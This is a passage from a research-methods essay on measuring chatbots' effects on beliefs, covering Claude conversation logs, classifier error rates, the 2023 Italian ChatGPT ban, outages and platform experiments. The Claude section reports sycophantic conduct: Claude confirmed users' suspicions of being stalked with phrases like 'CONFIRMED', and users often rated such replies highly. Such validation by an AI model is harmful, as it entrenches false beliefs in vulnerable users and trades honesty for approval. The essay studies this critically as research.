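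Two registered trials study related questions by introducing AI rather than removing it. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (Eke, 2026) describes a trial that gave university students in Benin a WhatsApp chatbot around the April 2026 presidential election, to measure their knowledge, beliefs and votes. *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Cao, 2026) describes a study of how adopting AI affects political attitudes in Latin America, which is due to run until the end of December 2026. Both trials examine what happens when people start using AI, and established users may respond differently.

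Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to hide Google's AI summaries from a random group for two weeks. The extension moved the other results up to fill the space, and most participants did not work out what the experiment was about. On searches that would have shown a summary, hiding it raised clicks on ordinary results from 0.38 to 0.61 per search, but people rated their search experience about the same. Agarwal and Sen did not set out to measure beliefs. Adding a news quiz and ratings of disputed claims to this design would show whether AI summaries affect what people know, with much less risk of demand effects than asking them to give up ChatGPT.

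A deactivation experiment on beliefs would also have to be larger than the one on loneliness. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, it would need nearly 1,600 people per group to finish. About 570 per group would be enough if people's answers before the break closely predicted their answers after it (a correlation of 0.8). An experiment that quizzed people on events that happened during the break would need the larger number, because nobody could answer those questions beforehand.

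## What 1.5 million Claude conversations can and cannot show

Platform logs record how people use a chatbot when no researcher has asked them to do anything, whereas people paid $40 a week to give up ChatGPT know they are in a study. The logs also cover far more people than any experiment, including heavy users who would turn down the $40. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto searched such logs for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

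### Sorting conversations that nobody reads

The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer app between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that were unlikely to matter, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales, following written definitions. It also summarized the conversations, and software grouped similar summaries. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read descriptions of common patterns instead of the conversations themselves.

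Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Researchers can seldom tell any of this from a transcript, so the study measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. The paper compares this to seeing a doctor, who controls access to medicine and knows more than the patient. This creates a potential for harm, but whether harm follows depends on what the doctor does.

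The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Severe | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 |

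In one group of severe cases, Claude told users they were right that they were being stalked or watched, using phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Claude rarely invented false claims outright, and most often contributed to reality distortion by agreeing with what the user already suspected. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

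The ratings for values and actions depend heavily on what the user does. If someone asks Claude to make every decision for them, the conversation might be rated severe even if all the advice is excellent.

### What a transcript leaves out

Ana spent an evening asking a chatbot whether her employer reads her messages. Suppose it told her that her employer almost certainly does. The transcript would not include her confidence the next morning, Y(1), because nobody asked her for it. It would also lack her confidence before the chat and what she would have believed without the chat, Y(0). Nor would it show whether the chatbot was right. Many of the flagged conversations have this last gap, because the most common subject of potential reality distortion was what other people think or feel, and Opus had only the user's account of those people.

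The conversations also don't show what happens outside the chat. Ana's sister may talk her out of the idea, or a colleague may share the same suspicion. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone came back the next day more convinced.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user telling Claude "you've opened my eyes" or regretting a message that Claude had drafted ("it wasn't me"). Opus found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgments in none. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret sending a message will never tell the chatbot. That is reasonable for regret, but the number of people whose beliefs Claude changed could be lower than the figure for beliefs suggests, because some of these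 users may have already held the belief or would have reached it by searching the web.

In most conversations with potential for reality distortion, the claims became more elaborate as the chat went on. This could be because Claude strengthened the belief or because the user was gradually explaining what they had already thought for months.

### Counting something rare

Even a very good classifier makes serious errors when it looks for rare cases. Imagine 1.3 million conversations, of which 1,000, or 1 in 1,300, are truly severe. An invented classifier catches 90% of the severe cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It correctly flags 900 conversations, but it also flags 1,299 of the 1,299,000 harmless ones:

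share of flags that are right = 900 ÷ (900 + 1,299) = 41%

A company that simply counted flags would report a rate of 1 in 591, more than twice the true one.

In the Claude study, 1 in 1,300 is the share of conversations that Opus flagged, and the true rate is unknown. It can be worked out from the share flagged if the classifier's error rates are known:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (share of true cases caught − false-flag rate)

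The table applies this to a flagged share of 1 in 1,300, again assuming that the classifier catches 90% of true cases.

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | True rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,170 | 100% |
| 0.01% | about 1 in 1,350 | 87% |
| 0.05% | about 1 in 3,300 | 35% |
| 0.07% | about 1 in 13,000 | 9% |

The false-flag rate must be below 0.08%, because at a higher rate Opus would have flagged more conversations than it did. Even with a false-flag rate below that limit, the true rate could be a tenth of the published one.

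Sharma and colleagues checked Opus's ratings against those of a person who rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. The two ratings matched 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The researchers had deliberately included many conversations that looked severe, which is a sensible way to test whether Opus recognizes such cases but gives little information about how often it wrongly flags ordinary conversations. Even if Opus had made no errors on 50 ordinary conversations, its false-flag rate could have been as high as 6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 ordinary conversations with no errors.

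Agreement "within one level" also counts a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe. If Opus rated 5% of the moderate cases as severe, they would make up about a quarter of the severe total. Other errors lower the counts. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the first filter removed 12% of those that Opus rated as having moderate or severe potential.

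The 95% confidence interval for signs of actual reality distortion runs from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it covers only sampling error and ignores misclassification, which a larger sample would not fix. The researchers caution against treating their rates as precise. Having people read a few hundred flagged conversations would be an efficient check, since it would directly measure the share of flags that are correct. Privacy rules prevented this for the main sample, but researchers could do it with conversations that users rated, because users who rate a conversation share its text with Anthropic.

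### Thumbs up, and more of them

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those with the same potential to distort values or actions. This fits the experiment in which 54.6% of people chose to keep the sycophantic chatbot.

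Approval fell below average when there were signs that Claude had actually distorted someone's values or actions. The method partly explains this result, because the classifier was designed to detect expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation highly, as one would expect if they thought they had learned the truth. These ratings don't show that users prefer such replies to the alternatives, since nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer.

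Training chatbots directly on these ratings might encourage the behavior. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit the behavior from Claude. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not much change how often disempowering answers appeared. The scoring did not favor the behavior as strongly as the thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably discourage it either.

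The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues warn that their data do not support attributing the rise to any model version, although Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time. The rise took several months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next.

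The six riskiest topics became more common, which may explain part of the increase but not all of it, because the rates also rose within those topics. The users may have changed too. Signs of vulnerability became more frequent, either because more people in distress were using Claude and rating it, or because the same people had become more willing to confide in it.

Changes in which conversations users rate could also produce a trend by themselves. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month. Of these, 4,000 are rated to complain about plain mistakes and 300 (3%) have disempowerment potential. If a better model then halves the number of mistakes, those complaints fall to 2,000 and total ratings fall to 8,000. If the number of conversations with disempowerment potential stays at 300, their share rises to 3.75%.

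Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to use ones that users had rated. Classifying a random sample every month, before deletion, would rule out changes in feedback habits as the cause of a trend, but not changes in who uses Claude. Comparing the same users just before and after an update would rule out the second cause, although other things may change in the same week.

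### Asking the users as well

A company can fill part of the gap by surveying the people whose conversations it holds. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs of emotional involvement, such as affection, loneliness or dependence. They concentrated on ChatGPT's voice mode and compared its heaviest users with a random sample of others. They also collected 4,076 responses through a pop-up survey.

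People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend showed more of these signs in their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting something real. The researchers had millions of conversations, but this comparison covered only about 400 volunteers, because it required conversations mostly in English and a completed survey about what users thought. They also surveyed users only once, so they could not measure change.

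The logs were more informative about how unevenly emotional use is spread. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never showed any given sign of emotional use. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. If severe cases on Claude are similarly concentrated, a rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations could reflect a small number of people who have such conversations very often.

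Phang and colleagues also provide an unusually clear example of selection bias. In an earlier sample of 398,707 conversations, most signs of emotional involvement were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text. Fang and colleagues' four-week trial randomly assigned people to voice or text and found no clear sign that voice users had more emotional conversations. The difference in the logs probably arose because people who want emotional contact choose voice, rather than because talking aloud makes people attached to a chatbot. The trial was fairly small and many participants had set topics, so it does not rule out a modest effect, but a gap as large as the one in the logs should have been visible.

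### How many people a chatbot could influence

Logs are most useful for measuring how often people encounter something. Researchers can use them to count how many people receive a message, while survey experiments estimate how much the message affects its recipients.

Before the November 2026 US elections, Anthropic analyzed 250,000 US conversations from one week. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) dates that week to 21–27 September. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of these conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, someone asked whom or what to vote for.

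The 0.51% amounts to about 1,275 conversations, and the 0.01% to 25. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would produce 25 flags even if nobody had asked for voting advice, but the same error rate would barely change the 0.51% figure. EconoTimes reports that 0.01% was the upper end of Anthropic's confidence interval. The requests were clearly rare that week, but their exact number is uncertain.

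Such figures also depend on definitions. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, another analysis of Anthropic's data, classified about half a percent of American conversations as political. Anthropic's figure was 5.75%, but its category was broader and included conversations in which people dealt with government services or researched public policy.

Timing matters even more. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, such as elections for judges. Chatbots may be able to influence these votes most, since people have usually heard little about the candidates. A trial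 on presidential candidates would not measure that effect, and an average over all political conversations would hide how often people ask for this kind of help.

The share of conversations about an election also doesn't show what share of voters had them. If every user had 20 conversations a week and those interested in the election asked about it in one of them, 0.51% of conversations would come from about 10% of users. If the interested users asked every day, the same 0.51% would come from far fewer users. Companies can link conversations to accounts, so they could publish the share of users as well as the share of conversations.

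### When the company assigns the version

Researchers can use conversation logs to measure cause and effect when a company randomly assigns a model, feature or setting to its users. Suppose Anthropic gave a randomly chosen half of its users a version of Claude that asked about their priorities before advising them. If the two groups' conversations later differed by more than chance would produce, the version would have caused the difference.

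This would let researchers study outcomes too rare for a survey experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall from a rate of 1 in 1,300, they would need about 460,000 conversations in each group, and more if many came from the same people. Recruiting on that scale would be too expensive, but a popular chatbot produces that many conversations in less than a day.

Even a randomized experiment can mislead if it measures the outcome poorly. Phang and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a warmer personality may write more affectionate messages whatever the user does. Running a classifier on the chatbot's messages would then show a difference between versions even if users were unaffected. Researchers could classify only the users' messages, but asking random samples of both groups what they believe or how they feel would be better. They would also have to compare everyone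 assigned to each version, not just people who rated a conversation or raised a personal problem.

In a published trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, Fang and colleagues measured well-being, but they studied recruited volunteers instead of ordinary customers. OpenAI set up special accounts and used hidden instructions to make the chatbot's voice either more engaging or more distant than usual. The engaging voice showed more emotional warmth than the distant one, but users did not clearly show more warmth in return. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, so differences in who dropped out could have affected the comparison.

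OpenAI could have assigned these voices to millions of customers without telling them. Phang and colleagues argue that experiments on emotional well-being should require users' informed consent, particularly when researchers are looking for harm. Asking for consent makes the sample less representative and may change how people behave. But companies already release new versions to everyone at once. If a version is harmful, this exposes more people than a randomized trial would and leaves no comparison group for measuring the harm.

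### Who gets to ask the questions

Companies decide which of these studies happen and which results the public sees. Anthropic published unflattering findings about Claude, and Sharma and colleagues released their classification instructions so that other companies could repeat the analysis. But outsiders can't know what a company has measured and not published.

Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot program in which three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, and the teams were free to publish inconvenient results. The Stanford team found that people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo,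 in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

The research groups' independence was limited. Anthropic chose groups it already had relationships with. The groups wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups received only categories and percentages. Anthropic altered or removed fewer than 5% of the categories, those describing how users got around its safeguards, and told the groups when it did so.

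The wording of a question could distort the results, and this was hard to notice because nobody could read the conversations. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to conversations with its own users. Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks, which the outside groups could not do because each new set of results needed a privacy review. The program also covered only existing conversations, so the groups could not assign users to different versions of Claude or ask them what they believed.

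## Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban and other natural experiments

Researchers outside AI companies can't decide who gets which version of a chatbot, but regulators, software updates and server failures sometimes change people's access. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ruled that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data it used to train ChatGPT, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after addressing the regulator's concerns. People in Italy had not chosen to stop using ChatGPT, and people in neighboring countries still had it, so researchers could compare the two groups.

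### Italian programmers and their neighbors

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, to follow more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compared the four working days from Monday 3 April with the same weekdays a week earlier.

A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in Italy from a week earlier with the change in its neighbors over the same period. Looking only at Italy would mix the ban's effect with that of other changes, such as the approach of Easter, while comparing the countries only after the ban would mix it with long-standing differences between them. These invented figures show the share of programmers who add code on a given day.

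| | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 24% | 21% | −3 points |
| Neighboring countries | 26% | 25% | −1 point |

effect = (21 − 24) − (25 − 26) = −2 percentage points

With thousands of users and several dates, researchers estimate the same quantity from an equation:

Y(i,t) = α(i) + λ(t) + β × Italy(i) × After(t) + ε(i,t)

Y(i,t) is the outcome for user i on date t, α(i) is that user's usual level, and λ(t) is the effect of the date on all users. Italy(i) × After(t) equals 1 for Italian users once the ban has begun and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of the ban. The last term is chance variation. In the example, the usual level for Italians is 24% and the date lowers everyone's figure by 1 point, so the expected figure without the ban is 23%. The actual figure is 21%, so β is −2. Kreitmeir and Raschky also allowed for the day of the week and for separate trends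 in Italy and the other countries.

### Three analyses, three different answers

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while the ban was still in force. They studied about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of the ban, the chance that users who listed an employer or other organization would release a version of their software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, half its usual level of 2.4%. They detected no effect after that.

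Releases were their preferred outcome, but they also tested three broader measures of activity and repeated all four tests for users without an organization. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant. If the ban had done nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still have been about one in three.

Their 2024 paper, which replaced this version, found no significant effect on output overall. Unexpectedly, among users with newer accounts, opened in 2017 or later, the chance of producing anything on a given day rose by 1.9 points from an average of about 23%, though this was only marginally significant. A measure of how many of their proposed changes other programmers accepted rose more clearly. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code they could not recognize as faulty, but acknowledge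 that it may simply have distracted them. More experienced users produced about as much as before, although they resolved somewhat fewer reported problems.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Productivity, which they measured by counting new projects, code changes and requests to merge code, fell by 6.4% during the ban.

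| Analysis | Period studied after the ban began | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Two working days | No significant change in releases | Fewer releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Four working days | More output | No significant change in output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Four weeks | 15.2% less output | No significant change in output |

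Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to show how a ban affects software projects. But their own overall results were similar when they used only the first week of the ban, so the short period can't fully explain why the two analyses disagree. The analyses also use different comparison countries and define beginners differently, as the newest half of accounts in one and the newest quarter in the other. The 2024 paper recorded whether people did anything on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted how much they did. A beginner who worked on more days but made fewer changes would therefore look more productive in the 2024 paper and less productive in Bonabi and colleagues' analysis. Until someone runs both methods on the same users, the ban is poor evidence about whether ChatGPT helped beginners.

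### Would Italy have moved in parallel?

All three analyses rely on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the ban, activity in Italy would have changed by the same amount as in the comparison countries. In the invented example, this means that Italian activity would have fallen by 1 point. If an Italian technology conference had kept programmers from working that week, the estimated effect of the ban would wrongly include the drop in activity caused by the conference.

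Researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends before the event being studied. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant differences in trend in the days before the ban. They also ran two placebo tests, one as if the ban had begun a week earlier and one for the week before Easter 2022. Neither test produced the same pattern. The results also changed little when they left out each comparison country in turn.

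Such checks can miss differences large enough to matter. Bonabi and colleagues found no significant difference between the last week before the ban and any earlier week. But in the first two weeks of their data, Italian productivity relative to the other countries was about 6% higher than in that last week, a difference about as large as the effect they attribute to the ban. Averaging their weekly estimates and using only the last four weeks before the ban as the baseline reduces the estimated fall in productivity from 6.4% to about 4%.

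The period after ChatGPT returned provides another check, because Italians then had the same access as before the ban and any difference from the baseline should disappear. The difference in productivity did disappear. But an index of knowledge sharing, which counts activities such as reviewing other people's code, was 9.6% higher than before the ban, even though it had not fallen significantly during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that getting ChatGPT back freed up time to help others. However, Italians also had ChatGPT in the baseline weeks, so the rise could equally mean that Italy and the comparison countries had begun to follow different trends.

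The confidence intervals don't cover this kind of drift. They reflect variation between tens of thousands of programmers, but the ban happened only once, in one country. Adding more Italian programmers to the sample would not help separate the ban's effect from that of anything else that happened in Italy that month.

### People who got around the ban

Many Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. If a share c of users keep access this way, then

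measured effect ≈ (1 − c) × true effect

If losing ChatGPT reduces output by 10% but 40% of users keep access, the measured fall will be 0.6 × 10% = 6%. Researchers who know what share of users lost access can divide the measured fall by that share to recover the true effect, just as they divide an intention-to-treat effect by the rise in use.

The value of c in Italy is unknown. Kreitmeir and Raschky report in their first paper that Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points, on an index with a maximum of 100, on the first working day of the ban. Over that week, use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%. These figures show that people looked for ways around the ban, but not how many succeeded. Bonabi and colleagues treat the first week as largely free of VPN use, even though searches about VPNs surged that week.

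The formula also assumes that people who get around a ban would have been affected as much as everyone else. Heavy users have the most reason to install a VPN, and if they are also the people ChatGPT affects most, the measured effect will shrink further.

GitHub's records also can't identify the programmers who had never used ChatGPT. If 30% of beginners used it and 40% of those users kept access during the ban, only 18% of beginners lost access. For output to fall by 15.2% across all beginners, those 18% would have had to cut theirs by about 84%, unless they had been unusually productive before the ban. Either many more beginners relied on ChatGPT in early 2023, or the 15.2% estimate is too high.

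Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their estimates as a lower bound because some people circumvented the ban. But their first paper suggests that output fell because programmers spent time finding ways around the block. The ban caused that loss of time, but lacking ChatGPT would not have, so the estimates may not be a lower bound on the effect of being without ChatGPT. A regulator considering a similar ban would want to count both effects.

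### Why a short ban reveals little about beliefs

Like deactivation, a ban may prevent further changes in belief without undoing earlier ones. A programmer who loses a coding tool may work differently the same afternoon, but someone who has come to distrust vaccines over months of conversations with a chatbot will not start trusting them because it is briefly unavailable. Italy also blocked ChatGPT only four months after its release, which left little time for beliefs to change before the ban.

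Suppose each week of use moves a person's opinion by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, or about 5 points in a year. A four-week ban would prevent a shift of 0.4 points in each user. If 18% of the population lost access, the national average would differ by 0.07 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a survey would need nearly two million people in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A study could therefore find no effect on opinion even if the chatbot was changing its users' views substantially.

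The Italian studies measured code and, in one case, share prices. They did not try to measure chatbots' effects on people's beliefs or decisions. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to the technology lost about 9% during the ban relative to shares in less exposed firms. The drop reflects investors' beliefs about ChatGPT's value to those firms, not beliefs the investors got from ChatGPT.

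### A model update and an online community

A company that updates a chatbot usually changes it for users everywhere, which leaves no Italy and no France to compare. Researchers can instead use an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before the update and measures how far later data depart from it:

Y(t) = a + b × t + j × After(t) + s × After(t) × (t − T)

T is the date of the update, b is the earlier trend, j is any immediate jump, and s is the change in slope. The projected trend takes the place of a comparison group.

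Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, applied this approach to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people with AI companions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o, which many members had used to build their companions. The researchers collected 41,867 posts and comments and scored the words in them for pleasantness and for a sense of control. Both scores had been rising slowly and began to fall after the release, though neither changed much on the day itself. The pleasantness score went from gaining 0.00017 a day to losing 0.00033. At that rate, after 60 days it would be 0.03 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than if the old trend had continued.

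The main rival explanation is that the mix of posts changed. Reddit limits how many posts researchers can retrieve at once, so between October and December 2025 Lee and colleagues collected the community's highest-scoring posts and its newest ones, then added others by the same users. Popularity therefore played a larger part in selecting older posts than recent ones. If popular posts are more cheerful, the tone would seem to decline even if nobody's mood had changed. Publicity about AI companions may also have brought in different people, much as changes in who rates conversations could explain the trend in Claude's logs. In interviews and survey answers, members described the update as distressing, so at least some of them did react to it, but the time series is weak evidence of how large the reaction was.

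The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 raises a similar problem. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and about using it for mental health support began to rise soon afterward. The analysis covers 137,154 posts, but it allowed trends to change direction only at the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. A rise that began a few weeks later for some other reason would still be assigned to one of those releases. Dai and colleagues say that causal claims would require a full interrupted time series with further checks. Posts also reflect what people think is worth posting, so attachment may have become easier to admit rather than more common.

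### ChatGPT's launch and who was exposed to it

ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once in November 2022, but it was much more useful for some purposes than for others. Researchers can therefore compare heavily exposed groups with lightly exposed ones before and after the launch.

In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,391 courses at an American university. They measured exposure by the share of the final grade that came from unsupervised work, such as essays and take-home problems. They used each course's 2019 syllabus because instructors might have changed their assessments in response to ChatGPT. If students were handing in ChatGPT's work as their own, grades should have risen more in courses with a larger share of unsupervised work.

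The main rival explanation is COVID-19. Between 2020 and 2022, grades in the exposed courses fell relative to the others by 0.060 points on a four-point scale, and nobody knows how much of that difference would have remained without ChatGPT. The researchers write the effect as

effect of ChatGPT = 0.010 − λ × (−0.060)

where λ is the share of the pandemic difference that persisted. If none did, the effect is 0.010 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If all of it did, the effect is about 0.07 points and statistically significant. Both are small compared with the 0.3 points or so between a B and a B+. How interested students said they were in the subject also depended on the assumption, rising with one and not changing significantly with the other.

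This design measures only differences between courses. If ChatGPT had raised grades equally in all of them, for example by helping students revise for exams, the estimate would be zero.

The choice of comparison group can also determine the result. Several studies found that people asked fewer questions in online forums after ChatGPT launched, including an 8.3% fall in Reddit communities that give advice. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly with other communities, and estimated a 5.1% rise. The confidence interval runs from about −3% to about +14%, so it excludes most of the declines in earlier studies. Launch studies have not settled whether people have stopped asking each other for advice, a question that matters for later work on beliefs.

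### What 200,000 households did online

Researchers can use browsing records to follow the same people from before ChatGPT's launch until long after it. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used records from home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They calculated how useful ChatGPT would have been for the websites each household visited in 2021, and used this score to predict which households would adopt it. They did this instead of comparing adopters directly with other households because the two groups may have differed in many ways. The score plays the same role as the random offer of a chatbot in a trial, but it was not randomly assigned.

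They estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised the leisure share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points, while time on productive tasks such as job hunting stayed the same. They attribute this to ChatGPT making those tasks faster, which left more time for entertainment.

An effect of 30 points is very large, and the estimate relies on a weak relationship between the score and ChatGPT use. Households whose score was one standard deviation higher were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The implied difference in their leisure share is about 0.75 points (30 × 0.025). The analysis divides this difference by 0.025, so if anything else contributed to it, that contribution would be magnified 40 times.

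The most obvious alternative explanation is that 2021 was an unusual year. That year, households that scored highly spent much of their time on sites for schoolwork, job searches or information. Some of their children later returned to classrooms and some of the adults found jobs, which would have raised the leisure share without ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues adjust for demographics, region and the broad mix of sites each household visited, but they can't observe every change in a family's circumstances. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* points out that the data exclude smartphones. If exposed households moved their practical tasks to phones faster than others did, their computer use would seem to shift toward leisure.

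The declines in browsing were concentrated on sites such as search engines and news. None of this measures belief, but researchers could link similar browsing records to surveys to see whether people who read less news after adopting a chatbot also come to know or believe different things.

### Outages and decisions to trade

Natural experiments on beliefs, votes, personal conflicts or health decisions are hard to find, but ChatGPT outages have produced evidence about one consequential decision, whether to buy or sell shares. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines trading during these outages. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% lower than average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where two of the three researchers work.

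Outages may also affect which trades people make. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which small investors' trades began to follow an AI-generated measure of sentiment soon after ChatGPT's release, but stopped following it during outages. That change is harder to attribute to a quiet market day, which would reduce trading without necessarily changing its direction.

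Outages have two advantages over a ban. They happen repeatedly, and most end before people can adapt. But their timing isn't random. Heavy demand can overload a chatbot, and a failure at a cloud computing company can take down both the chatbot and trading apps. Researchers can check for wider problems like these by looking at traders that don't need a chatbot. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, includes a test of automated programs that trade on blockchains. In a sample screened for cloud failures, the programs traded within a few percent of their usual rate during outages. A study of human decisions could use the same check. If the automated traders stopped too, the cause would probably be something wider than the chatbot.

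A fall in trading during an outage may also be only a delay. An investor who can't consult ChatGPT at 11 a.m. may make the same trade at 3 p.m., so researchers also need to examine trading in the hours after the outage.

### Data for a study of beliefs

To measure how an unexpected change to a chatbot affected people's beliefs, a study would need a survey that was already running, because researchers cannot go back and ask what people believed before the change. The survey would have to ask the same people the same questions every few weeks, in both affected and unaffected places. The study would also need records of who used which chatbot before the change and who kept access afterwards. Without those records, the results would average in people who never used the chatbot and understate the effect on those who did.

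In May 2025, Grok made unprompted claims about South Africa, and their effect on users' views would be difficult to measure. Researchers would have needed Grok users' views on South Africa from before that week, along with the views of similar people who used other chatbots. They would also have needed to know who saw the claims, since news coverage reached people who had never used Grok.

Some changes are easier to anticipate, such as a company launching a feature in some regions months before others. Researchers can then survey people in both sets of regions before the first launch, though they would need to check that the company did not start where interest was growing fastest. Researchers can also use an age limit to compare people just below it with people just above it, who should otherwise be much alike. A limit of 18 would work poorly for studying politics, because people in most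 countries also gain the right to vote at that age. Teenagers who lie about their age would make the estimated effect smaller, just as VPN users do.

Because ballots are secret, researchers can link chatbot records only to how people say they voted or, in places such as the United States, to public records of whether they voted. To study conflicts, they would need dated events such as formal complaints or separations, which are rare and may come months after a conversation. Outages are most promising for studying health decisions, because hospitals and telephone advice lines record when people contact them. Researchers could compare calls during an outage with calls at the same hour in other weeks, then check whether any extra callers had only called earlier than they otherwise would have.

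## From study results to population estimates and policy

Regulators make rules for millions of people, but each of these eight cases covers a particular set of people for a few minutes to a few weeks.

| Case | What varied | Comparison | Outcome | People | Duration | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live chats about quarrels | Approving chatbot | Critical chatbot | Stated willingness to make peace | 800 Americans | One chat | No neutral chatbot |
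| Thirty decisions | Ordinary or more sycophantic chatbot | No chat | Choices, mostly for small sums | 1,510 Americans | A few minutes per chat | Unfamiliar, low-stakes decisions |
| Persuasion on 707 issues | Chatbot arguing for a stance | No persuasive chat | Rated agreement | 42,357 British adults | About nine minutes | Paid attention |
| Covert persuasion | Hidden instruction to argue about basic income | Ordinary assistant | Attitudes to basic income | 3,160 American voters | Eight weeks | Little exposure |
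| Hospital trial | Link to a chatbot | No link | Prescriptions and tests | 17,676 visits in Sichuan | One month | Link came with a prompt to prepare |
| Deactivation | Fourteen days without AI | One day without AI | Loneliness, social contact | 625 ChatGPT users | Two weeks | Uneven dropout |
| Claude logs | Nothing | None | Share of risky conversations | 1.5 million conversations | One week | No counterfactual, false flags |
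| Italian ban | Access to ChatGPT | Neighboring countries | Programmers' output | 36,000 to 88,000 GitHub users | Four days to four weeks | Trends may have differed anyway |

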